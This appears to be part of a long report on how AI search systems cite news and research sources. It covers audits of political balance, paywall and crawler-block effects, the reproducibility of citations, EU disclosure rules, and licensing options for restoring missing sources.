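An answer can be accurate and still leave out one side of a dispute, as an answer about Alder Street would if it never mentioned the traders' complaints. To find such gaps, testers first have to decide what a balanced answer would contain, because whether the citations look balanced depends on the standard used.

### Three baselines

Testers can compare a system's citations with the news the public reads, the results of an ordinary search, or the range of positions people hold on the question. Suppose a system's answers about Alder Street contain 20 news citations: 12 to a left-leaning city magazine, six to the centrist local newspaper and two to a right-leaning regional daily.

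| Baseline | What the baseline contains | What the citations contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' news reading | 30% left, 40% center, 30% right | 60% left, 30% center, 10% right | Unbalanced |
| First page of ordinary search | 60% left, 30% center, 10% right | The same | Balanced |
| Positions on the closure | It hurt shops; it helped them; it hurt them only at first | Articles taking all three positions | Balanced |

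If all 20 articles took the same position, the last result would change and the other two would not.

A regulator who worries about which publishers lose their audience can compare an AI system's citations with what the public reads, but a popular outlet may have published nothing on the question being asked. Comparing the citations with ordinary search results shows what changes for someone who switches from search to an AI system, but search results are slanted too.

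The range of positions is closest to what most people mean by viewpoint, and it is the hardest to measure. Someone has to decide which positions to include, since giving a baseless claim as much space as a well-supported one isn't useful balance. People also disagree about what an article argues. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes a dataset of the top ten news results from Google and Bing for 57 controversial queries, in which three crowd workers judged each article's stance. Their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (2026) points out that even a reliable count of articles for and against gives a coarse picture. A simple count would treat an opponent of the closure who objects to lost sales the same as one who objects to slower ambulances.

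### The IPPR test

In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google, whose AI Overviews answered 61 of them. It published the results in January 2026. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR switched off personalization and analyzed more than 2,500 links, counting only those in the text of an answer and counting repeated links once.

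The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, was a source for 52.5% of the AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers, but for none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. *The Guardian*, which leans left, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. Right-leaning outlets rarely appeared in ChatGPT's answers: *The Telegraph* was in 4%, GB News in 3%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. ChatGPT's sources don't match what the British public reads, the comparison IPPR emphasizes.

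Blocking explains the BBC's results well. OpenAI said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC was also missing from Gemini, which it could opt out of without affecting its place in Google Search, but it appeared in AI Overviews, where opting out at the time would have affected that place. The exception is Perplexity, which cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Tobitt reports that Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also works with third-party crawlers, and that it has updated its agreements so that these comply too.

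*The Guardian*'s contract with OpenAI may have led ChatGPT to cite it more often, but these figures don't show that. *The Guardian* was also Gemini's top source, and the five-point gap between the two systems could easily be due to chance with 100 queries. Its share of all links to news publishers was higher on Gemini (37%) than on ChatGPT (27%).

Ranking probably accounts for much of the rest, but access bans and paywalls could also have kept *The Telegraph* and the tabloids out of ChatGPT's answers. To separate these causes, a tester could record each outlet's robots.txt rules and paywall on the day of the test, then compare outlets with the same access. If two free, unblocked newspapers without deals still get very different numbers of citations, the cause must be ranking or what the newspapers cover.

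The sample is also small. The BBC's 52.5% is 32 of 61 overviews, so the true rate for similar queries could be anywhere from about 40% to 64%. IPPR's headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC is correct but relies on about three answers. Since some queries were about entertainment and sport, the low figures for right-leaning outlets don't show that ChatGPT left out right-wing arguments.

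### Which way do the citations lean?

Larger audits score the slant of every news outlet that AI systems cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 366,087 citations from people's real conversations with 12 models in spring 2025. News outlets received 9% of them. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 26.3% of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets.

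Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, but his scores are poorly suited to foreign outlets. They depend on whether the Americans who shared an outlet's links on Twitter were registered Democrats or Republicans. As a result, Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning, while *The Guardian* counts as centrist. *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC alone account for 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 points.

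*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI search engines, Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All eight leaned left on average by MBFC's slant ratings. An AI system might therefore lean left simply because ordinary search results do.

They also called an answer neutral only if its sources' ratings averaged exactly zero, and just 16% of Grok's answers passed. This is a poor measure of balance, because an answer that cites one far-left and one far-right site would pass, while one that cites two outlets slightly left of center would fail.

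*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) seems to contradict both studies. It found that Google's AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than appeared in Google's ordinary results.

| Audit | AI systems | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | OpenAI, Perplexity, Google | Midpoint of the slant scale | AI leans left |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six AI search engines | Midpoint of the slant scale | AI leans left, and so do Google and Bing |
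| Aral and colleagues | Google's AI answers | Google's ordinary results | AI is further right |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. If ordinary search results average −2 on MBFC's scale and AI answers average −1, the AI answers are left of the midpoint but right of ordinary search. But the findings are not all consistent. In the referral data that Zhou and colleagues collected, AI platforms sent visitors to outlets that were about as left-leaning as the ones search sent them to, or more so.

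Google's ordinary results are also a better baseline for some systems than for others. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the 100 sites AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the top 100 in Google's ordinary results. For an OpenAI model with web search, the overlap was only 25%.

### Why bans and citations can point in opposite directions

Access bans have removed mostly centrist and left-leaning outlets, so the pools of sources open to ChatGPT and Perplexity have shifted to the right. Their citations still lean left, which can happen when a system cites certain outlets heavily enough to outweigh the change in the pool.

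Suppose a system is four times as likely to cite a left-leaning or centrist outlet as a right-leaning one of the same size. Suppose bans then remove outlets that account for half of the traffic to left-leaning and centrist outlets, but remove no right-leaning ones.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool before the bans | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Citations before the bans | 47% | 47% | 6% |
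| Pool after the bans | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Citations after the bans | 44% | 44% | 11% |

The bans nearly double the right's share of citations, but the system still cites the left four times as often. Someone who audited the system only once, after the bans, would find that it leans left and miss the shift to the right. The real changes in the pools were much smaller than those in this example, so they would be even easier to miss.

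A system could have such a preference without any political intent. About 90 to 96% of the news citations in Yang's data went to outlets with high quality ratings. If fewer right-leaning outlets have high ratings, a system that selects for quality will also lean left. Models may also be biased toward particular outlets. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude favored *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN over Fox News and the *New York Post* when asked to attribute claims to a set of outlets. Those were small models from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Yang acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. A developer can get better evidence by running a paired access test with and without the banned outlets.

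### Party websites in Japan and the United States

Political parties want people to read their websites, so access restrictions should rarely keep those sites out of an answer. The sites are therefore useful for studying the effect of ranking alone.

In September 2025, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the policies of nine Japanese and five American parties (*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*). The party's own website received 61 to 63% of citations in Japan, compared with 27 to 44% in the United States. Part of the gap may come from how sources were classified. The models often cited a University of California archive of presidential speeches and papers, which the researchers counted as an academic source even though it holds politicians' own words.

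*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in May 2026 with new questions. GPT-5 now took 83.1% of its citations from the party's own site in Japan and 67.2% in the United States, while Claude Sonnet 4 took 53.7% and 16.5%. The American figures differed sharply between the ruling party and the rest.

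| Model | Own-site citations, Republican Party | Own-site citations, four opposition parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |

Being in power is probably not the main reason for the difference. Three of the four opposition parties are the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party. Journalists write little about them, so there are fewer other sources to cite besides the parties' own sites. The Democrats were also in opposition, but in the 2025 study, answers about them relied heavily on other people's accounts, as did answers about the Republicans.

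Pages from the Republican Party's own site were already scarce in ordinary search results about the party, so Claude and Gemini had few to choose from. The search results came from Brave, because AI companies don't disclose which search engines they use. Telling the models that the user was conservative, progressive or uninformed barely changed the kinds of publisher they cited.

Citing more primary sources doesn't always make an answer more balanced. A party's website is the best evidence of what the party proposes, but it rarely includes the case against the proposal. In the 2025 study, Mochizuki and colleagues favored party sites for questions about a party's policies, but noted that someone researching a product needs independent reviews as well as the maker's website. An answer that relies almost entirely on the party's site could be fine if the user asks what the party would do about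 debt, but one-sided if the user asks whether the plan would work.

### Why an outlet's slant is a weak guide to the answer

The same outlet publishes articles with different slants, and many articles have none. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, sampled equally from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. An AI model judged 61% of the 13,777 articles ideologically neutral, although only a third of the outlets were centrist. Labeling individual articles, as the tool in *Media Bias Detector* (2025) does, avoids inferring an article's slant from its outlet.

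AI systems also change the slant of what they summarize. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of these articles from the AI features in three web browsers. About 31% of the summaries of slanted articles were more neutral than the originals. Microsoft Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally. All three toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. The researchers suggest this may reflect how the original articles expressed their views.

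A system may also cite a source and hardly use it. Huang and colleagues found that social media and forums contributed much less to the text of answers than their share of the citations would suggest. And an answer can reflect the model's own opinion. *MillStone* (2025) asked nine models about contested issues without giving them any arguments. Seven overwhelmingly answered in favor of withdrawing the US penny, while Llama 3.1 8B answered in favor of keeping it every time.

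It is therefore better to examine the answers themselves. For each question, the tester asks people with different politics to list the positions a reader should hear about. The tester then runs a paired access test. At least two raters, who don't know which run produced each answer, mark the positions it includes. The tester should also report how often these raters agree, because people differ so much in judging stance.

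If a poor scan caused the Alder Street traders' survey to rank low and be left out of both answers, the comparison would correctly not count its absence as an effect of access.

### Other languages and local news

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) show how easily a missing source can mislead a tester. Their paper, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, evaluates an Icelandic public information service before a referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. The service's web-search mode, which used Google's Gemini, answered 287 questions without citing RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Of its citations to outlets covered by a national media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences.

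In another run, a few days apart from this one, the team put the same questions to a nearly identical setup that returned its citations as a structured list. That setup cited RÚV 50 times, and the audiences of the outlets it cited matched the population's balance of left and right. The system could evidently access RÚV, so a tester who saw only the first result and blamed a crawler block would have been wrong. Testers need to check an outlet's absence in repeated runs and more than one output format. Einarsson and colleagues also recommend scoring the balance of each answer as a whole, because every source in a one-sided answer can be acceptable by itself.

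Evidence from larger languages is also limited. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, submitted 500 Chinese queries to both search engines. Only about 3% of all cited sites appeared in both companies' AI overviews, and Baidu relied heavily on its own services. The answers were still close in meaning, with a median similarity score of 0.81. They may not have taken the same side, though, because two answers that disagree about whether Alder Street's shops suffered could also score high. Most of the queries were general-knowledge questions translated from English, so the study offers little evidence about political disputes.

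English-language sources may also crowd out local perspectives. Yang describes a study of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 election, in which the system relied heavily on British and American outlets in all the languages tested. Poor indexing, ranking or access restrictions could explain both this result and the weak Hindi results in the BBC news test, but neither study separates these causes.

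The evidence is thinnest for local news. IPPR warns that licensing could lock out small and local publishers, but that is a prediction. Findings on website popularity are mixed. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers linked less often to little-visited sites than ordinary search did, while Zhang and colleagues found that most AI search engines cited less popular sites than Google. A little-visited site may be a hobby blog, so neither result is much evidence about local newspapers. To test this directly, a researcher could ask an AI system about recent council decisions in 50 towns and record whether each answer cites a newsroom based there. When an answer cites none, the researcher would check whether a local newsroom had covered the decision and whether the system could open the article.

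## Keeping answers open to checking

Outsiders can test an AI system's accuracy and balance only if they can see what it did with its sources. A reader checking the answer about Alder Street might open the cited pages to see whether they support it. A researcher might repeat the search to see whether the result holds, and an auditor might try to find out which relevant sources the system could not reach.

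Because the Alder Street journal article is behind a paywall, most readers who follow a link to it can confirm that it exists but not that it reports a recovery in spending. A long quotation would help them check, but licensing deals may limit how much of the article an answer can quote.

The researcher needs the documents that the system searched. A developer can share a corpus of openly licensed text but usually can't share articles under more restrictive licenses, and a search provider's terms may forbid keeping the retrieved text. A list of DOIs and web addresses is a partial substitute, since someone with the right subscriptions could rebuild much of the corpus from it.

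The auditor has the hardest job, because the answer doesn't show which sources are missing. Anyone can find the local newspaper's access ban in its public robots.txt file. But no public file shows that the news agency's deal covers only training, or that the retail-data firm forbids customers from using its report with AI. Those terms are in contracts that the parties usually keep confidential.

### When licensed text is easier to check

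A publisher that supplies articles under contract can include a permanent identifier, a date and a version number with each one, and can later send any correction or retraction. Free copies often lack all of these. Any reader can use the free preprint of the Alder Street study to confirm the 6% fall in spending, but the preprint leaves out the later recovery. Citing it therefore makes the answer easier to check but more likely to mislead.

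Stored copies also go out of date. ChatGPT's cache held some pages for more than 90 days, so an answer could repeat a newspaper's mistake long after the paper had corrected it. A direct feed from the publisher would solve this if the contract required the publisher to send corrections and the AI company to replace its old copies. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a contract includes either requirement.

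Sources that don't require a paid license can have good version records. Wikipedia keeps each past revision of an article at its own web address, and arXiv numbers the versions of each preprint. A developer should record the version of every source, whatever its license.

### The Canadian AI News Audit

In *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen of McGill University tested how AI models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI use Canadian journalism. They ran one test without web search, to see what the models had learned in training, and another with it.

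For the first test, they used social media posts from 79 national outlets to pick the biggest stories of each day from January 2024 to mid-February 2026. This gave them 2,267 stories, a third in French. They turned each headline into a question and put it to an economy model and a flagship model from each company.

The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about stories from before their training cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. Of those answers, 92% gave no source.

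The 74% overstates what the models had learned. By the same measure, ChatGPT's economy model had at least partial knowledge of 89% of stories from before its cutoff and 72% of stories from after it, which it could not have seen in training. One reason may be that the questions included so much of the story. One asked, for example, what led Rachel Notley to step down as leader of Alberta's NDP in January 2024 "after nearly ten years at the helm". A model could write a plausible reply from that alone. When asked about Calgary's 2024 water crisis, ChatGPT's economy model invented a flash flood, but the actual cause was a burst water main.

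Accuracy is better evidence of learning. Among answers that showed knowledge of stories from before the cutoff, 37% of those from the economy models and 48% of those from the flagship models were accurate. For later stories, the figures fell to 11% and 7%. The models had evidently learned about the earlier events in training, but Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the information came from Canadian newspapers or from news agencies, Wikipedia and other public sources.

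In the second test, the four economy models had web search switched on and were asked about 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. The table shows the results for general questions with no request for sources.

| System | Answers covering some of the article's own reporting | Answers linking to any Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% |
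| Claude | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% |

Bridgman and Owen argue that such answers reduce the need to visit the newspaper. That may be true, but most of these answers paraphrased only part of the story. About 8% of all answers paraphrased the article closely, and fewer than 2% reproduced passages word for word.

The systems rarely named the outlet that had published the article. No system did so in more than 16% of its answers, although on average 28% of answers named some Canadian source in the text. ChatGPT named a Canadian source in 54% of its answers but almost never the one that had published the article.

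When a question named the outlet and asked for sources, the systems named that outlet in 74 to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name by default is a design choice. These percentages are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because a system could repeat the name from the question. Under their counting rule, an answer saying that the system couldn't find the *Toronto Star*'s report would still count as naming the *Star*.

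A column republished by the Local News Initiative, *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites*, states that 82% of answers involving web searches gave no source, but that figure comes from the test without search. It covers all answers about stories from before the cutoff, including those for which the model had no information.

### Signs of paywalled text

The systems covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles in 64% of answers and of free articles in 70%. Chance could explain the six-point gap, given 320 answers in one group and 240 in the other. The most likely reason for the similarity is that other sites had published the same facts for free.

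In some of the logs, models cited the addresses of paywalled pages, including pages from specialist outlets with strict paywalls, in answers that reproduced long passages word for word. This suggests more direct access, but Bridgman and Owen couldn't determine whether the text came through the paywall, from a stored copy or from another site.

A publisher could investigate this itself by adding a distinctive but harmless sentence to the subscribers' version of a few articles, then asking the AI systems about them. If the sentence turned up in an answer, the text must have come from behind the paywall at some point. The publisher's server logs might show whether the AI company's own crawler had fetched it.

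The audit has other weaknesses. AI models judged how much of each article an answer covered, and the researchers checked only 100 coded answers by hand. They also report that a small trial of flagship models with web search showed no significant differences from the economy models. However, their methods section gives a p-value below 0.001 for links to Canadian sites, which would be a significant difference.

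Repeating the audit would be cheap, since the AI companies' fees came to about $252, but getting the articles would be harder. Bridgman and Owen got them from Nexis Uni, a subscription database, and offer their data only on request. They couldn't have run the test without the full text of paywalled stories, which the database provided, and another team would probably need its own subscription.

### Why counting links misses what a system used

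In a spot check of the consumer products, Claude reported facts from a *Toronto Star* story about a canceled condo project but credited *Toronto Life*, a free site that had repeated them. If the *Star* then banned AI crawlers, it would still have zero links, so the ban would seem to have had no effect.

Answers from training memory may have no links. Even when a system searches, it may not show some of the pages it associates with a claim. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* (2026), Mohanadasan, the search specialist who withdrew his claim about a licensed tier, describes finding a hidden list of supporting pages beyond those ChatGPT visibly cited. One answer visibly cited a Cloudflare blog post but included *The Verge*'s coverage of the same story only in the hidden list.

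A tester can detect uncredited use by looking in an answer for an article's facts instead of a link to it. Bridgman and Owen identified five to eight distinctive details in each article, such as a dollar amount or the name of a witness, that were unlikely to appear in an answer by chance. For the local newspaper's investigation, one such detail would be that takings at 20 shops fell by 9%. If an answer includes both numbers, the tester checks whether anyone else published them. If no one did, the answer almost certainly draws on the investigation, whatever it cites. But the tester needs the full article to choose the details, so this method also depends on access.

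### Repeating the search

Even with full access, a researcher who repeats a question will often get different sources. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions to two ChatGPT models 20 times each. Of the pages that the newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, retrieved for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs and 7.7% in at least 14.

Researchers often measure the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of pages in both by the number in either. If each run retrieves 20 pages and nine appear in both, the overlap is 9 ÷ 31, or 0.29. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged about the same. The overlap rose to 0.40 when Jiang and colleagues compared websites instead of exact pages, so the system often found a different page on the same site.

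The sources that AI systems cite also change over time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared results collected at different times and found that 18% of links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped, against 45% in ordinary search. The answers' topics stayed largely the same, so a researcher may be able to reproduce an answer's content even when its citations have changed.

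*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of such studies, mentions a proposal to run each question seven or eight times but warns that this is only a starting point. Eight runs are too few to show that a system never cites an outlet. If the system cites the outlet in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it won't appear in any of the eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 29 runs.

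Researchers prefer the API because it is easier to automate, but it differs from the product in more than how often it cites Axel Springer's titles. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, ChatGPT gave an average of 22.0 citations per answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave 3.8 through the API. Google's averages were much closer, at 10.3 for AI Overviews and 11.5 for its API model. Using a smaller model is only part of the problem. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared corresponding OpenAI models in the product and the API and found that they often cited different sources, even when they gave the same answer. The Canadian audit used a small OpenAI model through the API, so its ChatGPT figures may not reflect what ChatGPT's users saw.

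The model can also change during a test. OpenAI withdrew two of the four models Jiang and colleagues were studying before the study was finished. In two other sessions, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice after 14 and 16 successful runs.

### When the measurements break

Much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's sources comes from data that OpenAI sends to the browser, which the company can change at any time. One field used to show which pipeline had supplied each search result, such as Bing or the scraping firm Bright Data. Mohanadasan compared his captures with those of two other users and found that the same page could arrive through different pipelines on different accounts. OpenAI removed the field on 21 July 2026. Researchers could still see the sources and citations, but they could no longer use the field to tell how a page had reached ChatGPT.

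This is one practitioner's account, though he based it on direct captures of the data. He notes that his findings go out of date quickly, since several had changed within ten days of his first article.

ChatGPT's citations shifted substantially both before and after the field disappeared. The search-data company Sistrix found that when ChatGPT changed models on 23 May, citations in its German answers shifted by 47% within 48 hours. Reddit's share of citations fell from 3.83% to an average of 0.52% in August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). In November, Crowe's *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (2026) reported that citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% although their Google rankings were stable. That figure is the largest fall, so the typical publisher may have lost much less.

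Some apparent drops may come from the measuring tools. Promptwatch, the firm behind the Reddit figures, suspects that ChatGPT changed how it selects sources but couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection. In October, several datasets showed a sharp fall in visits from ChatGPT. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* that analysts linked the fall to ChatGPT links that opened without the tags websites use to identify where visitors come from. So readers may have been clicking as often as before.

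These shifts also matter when choosing comparison outlets to test the effects of a ban or a licensing deal. If a change in ChatGPT mainly affects large publishers, the tester has to compare a large publisher with others of its size.

### What EU law makes public

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of text scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. The summary doesn't have to list individual works, and it can give limited detail about licensed data because the copyright owners already know what they licensed.

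The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its *General FAQ*, models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These rules mostly don't cover retrieval. Under the notice, companies don't have to disclose material that a model looks up while answering, unless they also train the model on it. According to a footnote, such material may strongly influence the answer, and companies may disclose it voluntarily. In the Alder Street example, the news agency's archive would fall under the summary's section on licensed training data, even though the system can't use it in answers. The local newspaper's ban on search crawlers would not have to appear anywhere.

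A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, may reach further. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the compliance deadline at the end of December. Services in this category must assess the risks they pose to society, undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying those risks.

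A researcher could argue that losing local news is such a risk and ask which outlets ChatGPT can't search. OpenAI could object that the answer would reveal trade secrets. Nobody has tested this yet. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

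### A record for one answer

Developers can keep better records without waiting for regulators. The record below covers the original answer about Alder Street, which cited the council and the cycling campaign. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did closing Alder Street to cars hurt the shops there? |
| Searches sent | "Alder Street closure shops impact"; "Alder Street footfall official" |
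| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 10:14 UTC |
| System | Product, model version, search provider, account tier, country |
| Run | 1 of 8 |

The searches matter because AI systems rewrite users' questions. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words, and it used only English searches in about 70% of runs on Chinese questions.

The next part lists the seven documents that the search considered.

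| Source | Outcome | License status | Version | Passage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council evaluation | Opened and cited | Openly licensed | Final report | Footfall up 12% |
| Wikipedia article | Opened, not cited | Openly licensed | Revision number | Council's footfall figure |
| Campaign blog post | Opened and cited | Free to read | Copy fetched 3 December | "Shops are thriving" |
| University preprint | Refused: CAPTCHA | Free to read | Version 1 | None |
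| Journal article | Refused: paywall, abstract only | Closed | Published version | None |
| Traders' survey | Not opened: ranked too low | Free to read | Bulletin 14 | None |
| National newspaper feature | Not opened: ranked too low, only the opening indexed | Closed | Copy indexed 20 November | None |

If a developer doesn't have permission to store passages from licensed sources, it can instead store a hash of each passage, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character changes. Someone with their own copy of the article can recalculate the hash and confirm that the passage is the same. This doesn't help readers without access, and a trivial change in spacing will produce a different hash unless the developer standardizes the text first.

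A search log can't include the other three documents because they were never in the index, so the developer needs a separate list of documents known to be excluded.

| Excluded source | Reason | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper's website | robots.txt bans the search crawler | 2 March 2026 |
| News agency's archive | Deal covers training only | 15 January 2026 |
| Retail-data firm's reports | Contract forbids use with AI | 9 June 2025 |

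If a contract is confidential, the developer could show its entry only to an auditor who agrees to keep it private. The list names publishers rather than articles, since the developer can't know everything on an excluded site. An auditor who sees the local newspaper on the list can visit its website, search for Alder Street and find the investigation within minutes. The auditor would have to buy the retail-data firm's report or ask the firm to find out what it reported.

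## Choosing how to close the gaps

How to regain access to a missing source depends largely on why it is missing. In the Alder Street example, getting the university preprint only requires a way past a CAPTCHA, but getting the retail-data firm's report requires a new contract. No remedy works for every source, and most remedies create a new imbalance.

| Remedy | Missing documents it could restore | Who pays | New distortion |
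|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own subscriptions | Preprint, journal article | Readers and their libraries | Better answers for people at rich institutions |
| Licenses bought by the developer | Any whose owner will sell | The developer | More evidence from publishers that sell |
| Marketplaces | Both newspapers | Developers, per use | Rewards popular subjects |
| Collective license | Both newspapers, news agency | Developers, at a joint price | Failed talks can remove a whole country's press |
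| Statutory license | The same, if it covers answers | Developers, at a set rate | A wrong rate affects everyone |
| Wider copyright exception | Local newspaper, unless it blocks crawlers | Publishers, in lost sales | More publishers may add paywalls |
| Open-access mandate | Journal article | Research funders | Favors well-funded research |
| Separate search and AI controls | None directly | Google, and publishers that lose visibility | The best outlets may leave first |
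| Public funding | New reporting, if openly licensed | Taxpayers | Dependence on the state |

### What a builder can do

Using the reader's own subscriptions costs the developer little, and the reader can open every source the answer cites. In the library-login experiment, one agent found nearly twice as many articles with a login, and the other found five times as many. A login helps less when the search fails. The index held only the opening of the national newspaper's feature on Alder Street, so the feature ranked too low for the system to ever try opening it.

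Subscription terms may also forbid automated reading, and publishers have reason to be wary. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes a single *Financial Times* trial account that used 700,000 IP addresses to request roughly a million articles within eight hours. A developer should get permission from the library and the publisher before giving an agent access, and limit the agent to the few pages that each question needs. Even then, a shopkeeper without a library login would miss the evidence, available to a professor with one, that spending on Alder Street recovered.

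Buying licenses gives every user the same sources, but big deals are getting harder to make. Pachal cites a publishing executive who said in October 2026 that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Smaller developers can instead buy pages from data brokers such as Exa, which charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. That price doesn't necessarily include the publisher's permission. Jonathan Roberts of the magazine publisher People Inc. told Pachal that brokers "do not create things, they resell things". A developer should ask a broker which publishers have agreed to the sale.

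Developers should keep restricted text in a separate store, as SILO and Munin do. They can then remove a publisher's text when a deal ends, give outsiders the openly licensed part of the corpus, and run a paired access test by switching the store off. This does not restore any sources, however, and the separation has to cover every index, as the Munin team's mistake showed.

The cheapest step is to tell users about relevant sources that the system couldn't open. The Alder Street answer could have ended with "A study of card spending over two years was behind a paywall, so this answer leaves out its results." A reader with access could then look it up. The system should mention only sources whose title or abstract closely matches the question, because people would stop reading the notices if every answer listed 20 unopened pages.

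### One budget, two purchases

Suppose a medical question service answers 100,000 questions a year and has $200,000 a year to spend on sources. It already uses the free abstracts in PubMed, which cover mainstream medicine well. It can afford either the full text of one large publisher's journals or a subscription index of abstracts from thousands of journals that PubMed leaves out, in fields such as nursing and physiotherapy. The service gets trial access to both and runs a paired access test on 500 of its users' questions. The figures are invented.

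| | One publisher's full text | Broad access to abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the material is relevant | 40 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Correct answers to those questions, before and after | 22, then 34 | 75, then 90 |
| Gain across all 500 questions | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Extra correct answers a year | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Cost per extra correct answer | $83 | $67 |

The abstracts look slightly better, but by only three answers in the test, which could easily be chance. The service should test more questions before relying on this result.

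The service should also consider how much harm the errors do. Suppose 30% of the answers that the full text corrects, and 10% of those that the abstracts correct, are about drug doses or dangerous side effects, which papers often report only in tables. If the service counts each of these serious errors as five ordinary ones, the full text scores 1,680 + 5 × 720 = 5,280 and the abstracts score 2,700 + 5 × 300 = 4,200. The full text scores higher whenever a serious error counts as more than about 2.4 ordinary ones.

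Existing subscriptions could reverse the choice again. Suppose 40% of the questions come from staff at hospitals that already subscribe to the publisher, on terms that let the service use the hospitals' logins. Buying the full text would then help only with the other 60%, and that option's score would fall to 3,168. The service would do better to buy the abstracts and use the hospitals' logins for full text. But users outside those hospitals would still get about 430 wrong answers a year on doses and side effects, so the service should warn them when it can't open a relevant paper.

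### What each side argues

Publishers argue that visits to their sites pay for reporting, and that AI companies use the reporting while keeping the visitors. Doug Leeds, who co-founded a licensing collective, compared the situation to Napster in an interview with the Reuters Institute at Oxford. He said the music-sharing service gave users a better product but would have bankrupted the people who made the music. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that AI companies would suffer too, because their systems need a continuous supply of good human writing and would get worse if the income behind it were destroyed.

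One objection is that few people ask chatbots about news. Publishers can reply that they also earn money from travel tips and background articles, and the Reuters Institute notes that AI is starting to replace searches for those. Another objection is that licensing money may not reach the people who do the work. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with the material's creators. Newspaper publishers can answer that they pay their reporters wages, unlike a forum that sells its users' posts, but a license fee doesn't oblige them to hire anyone.

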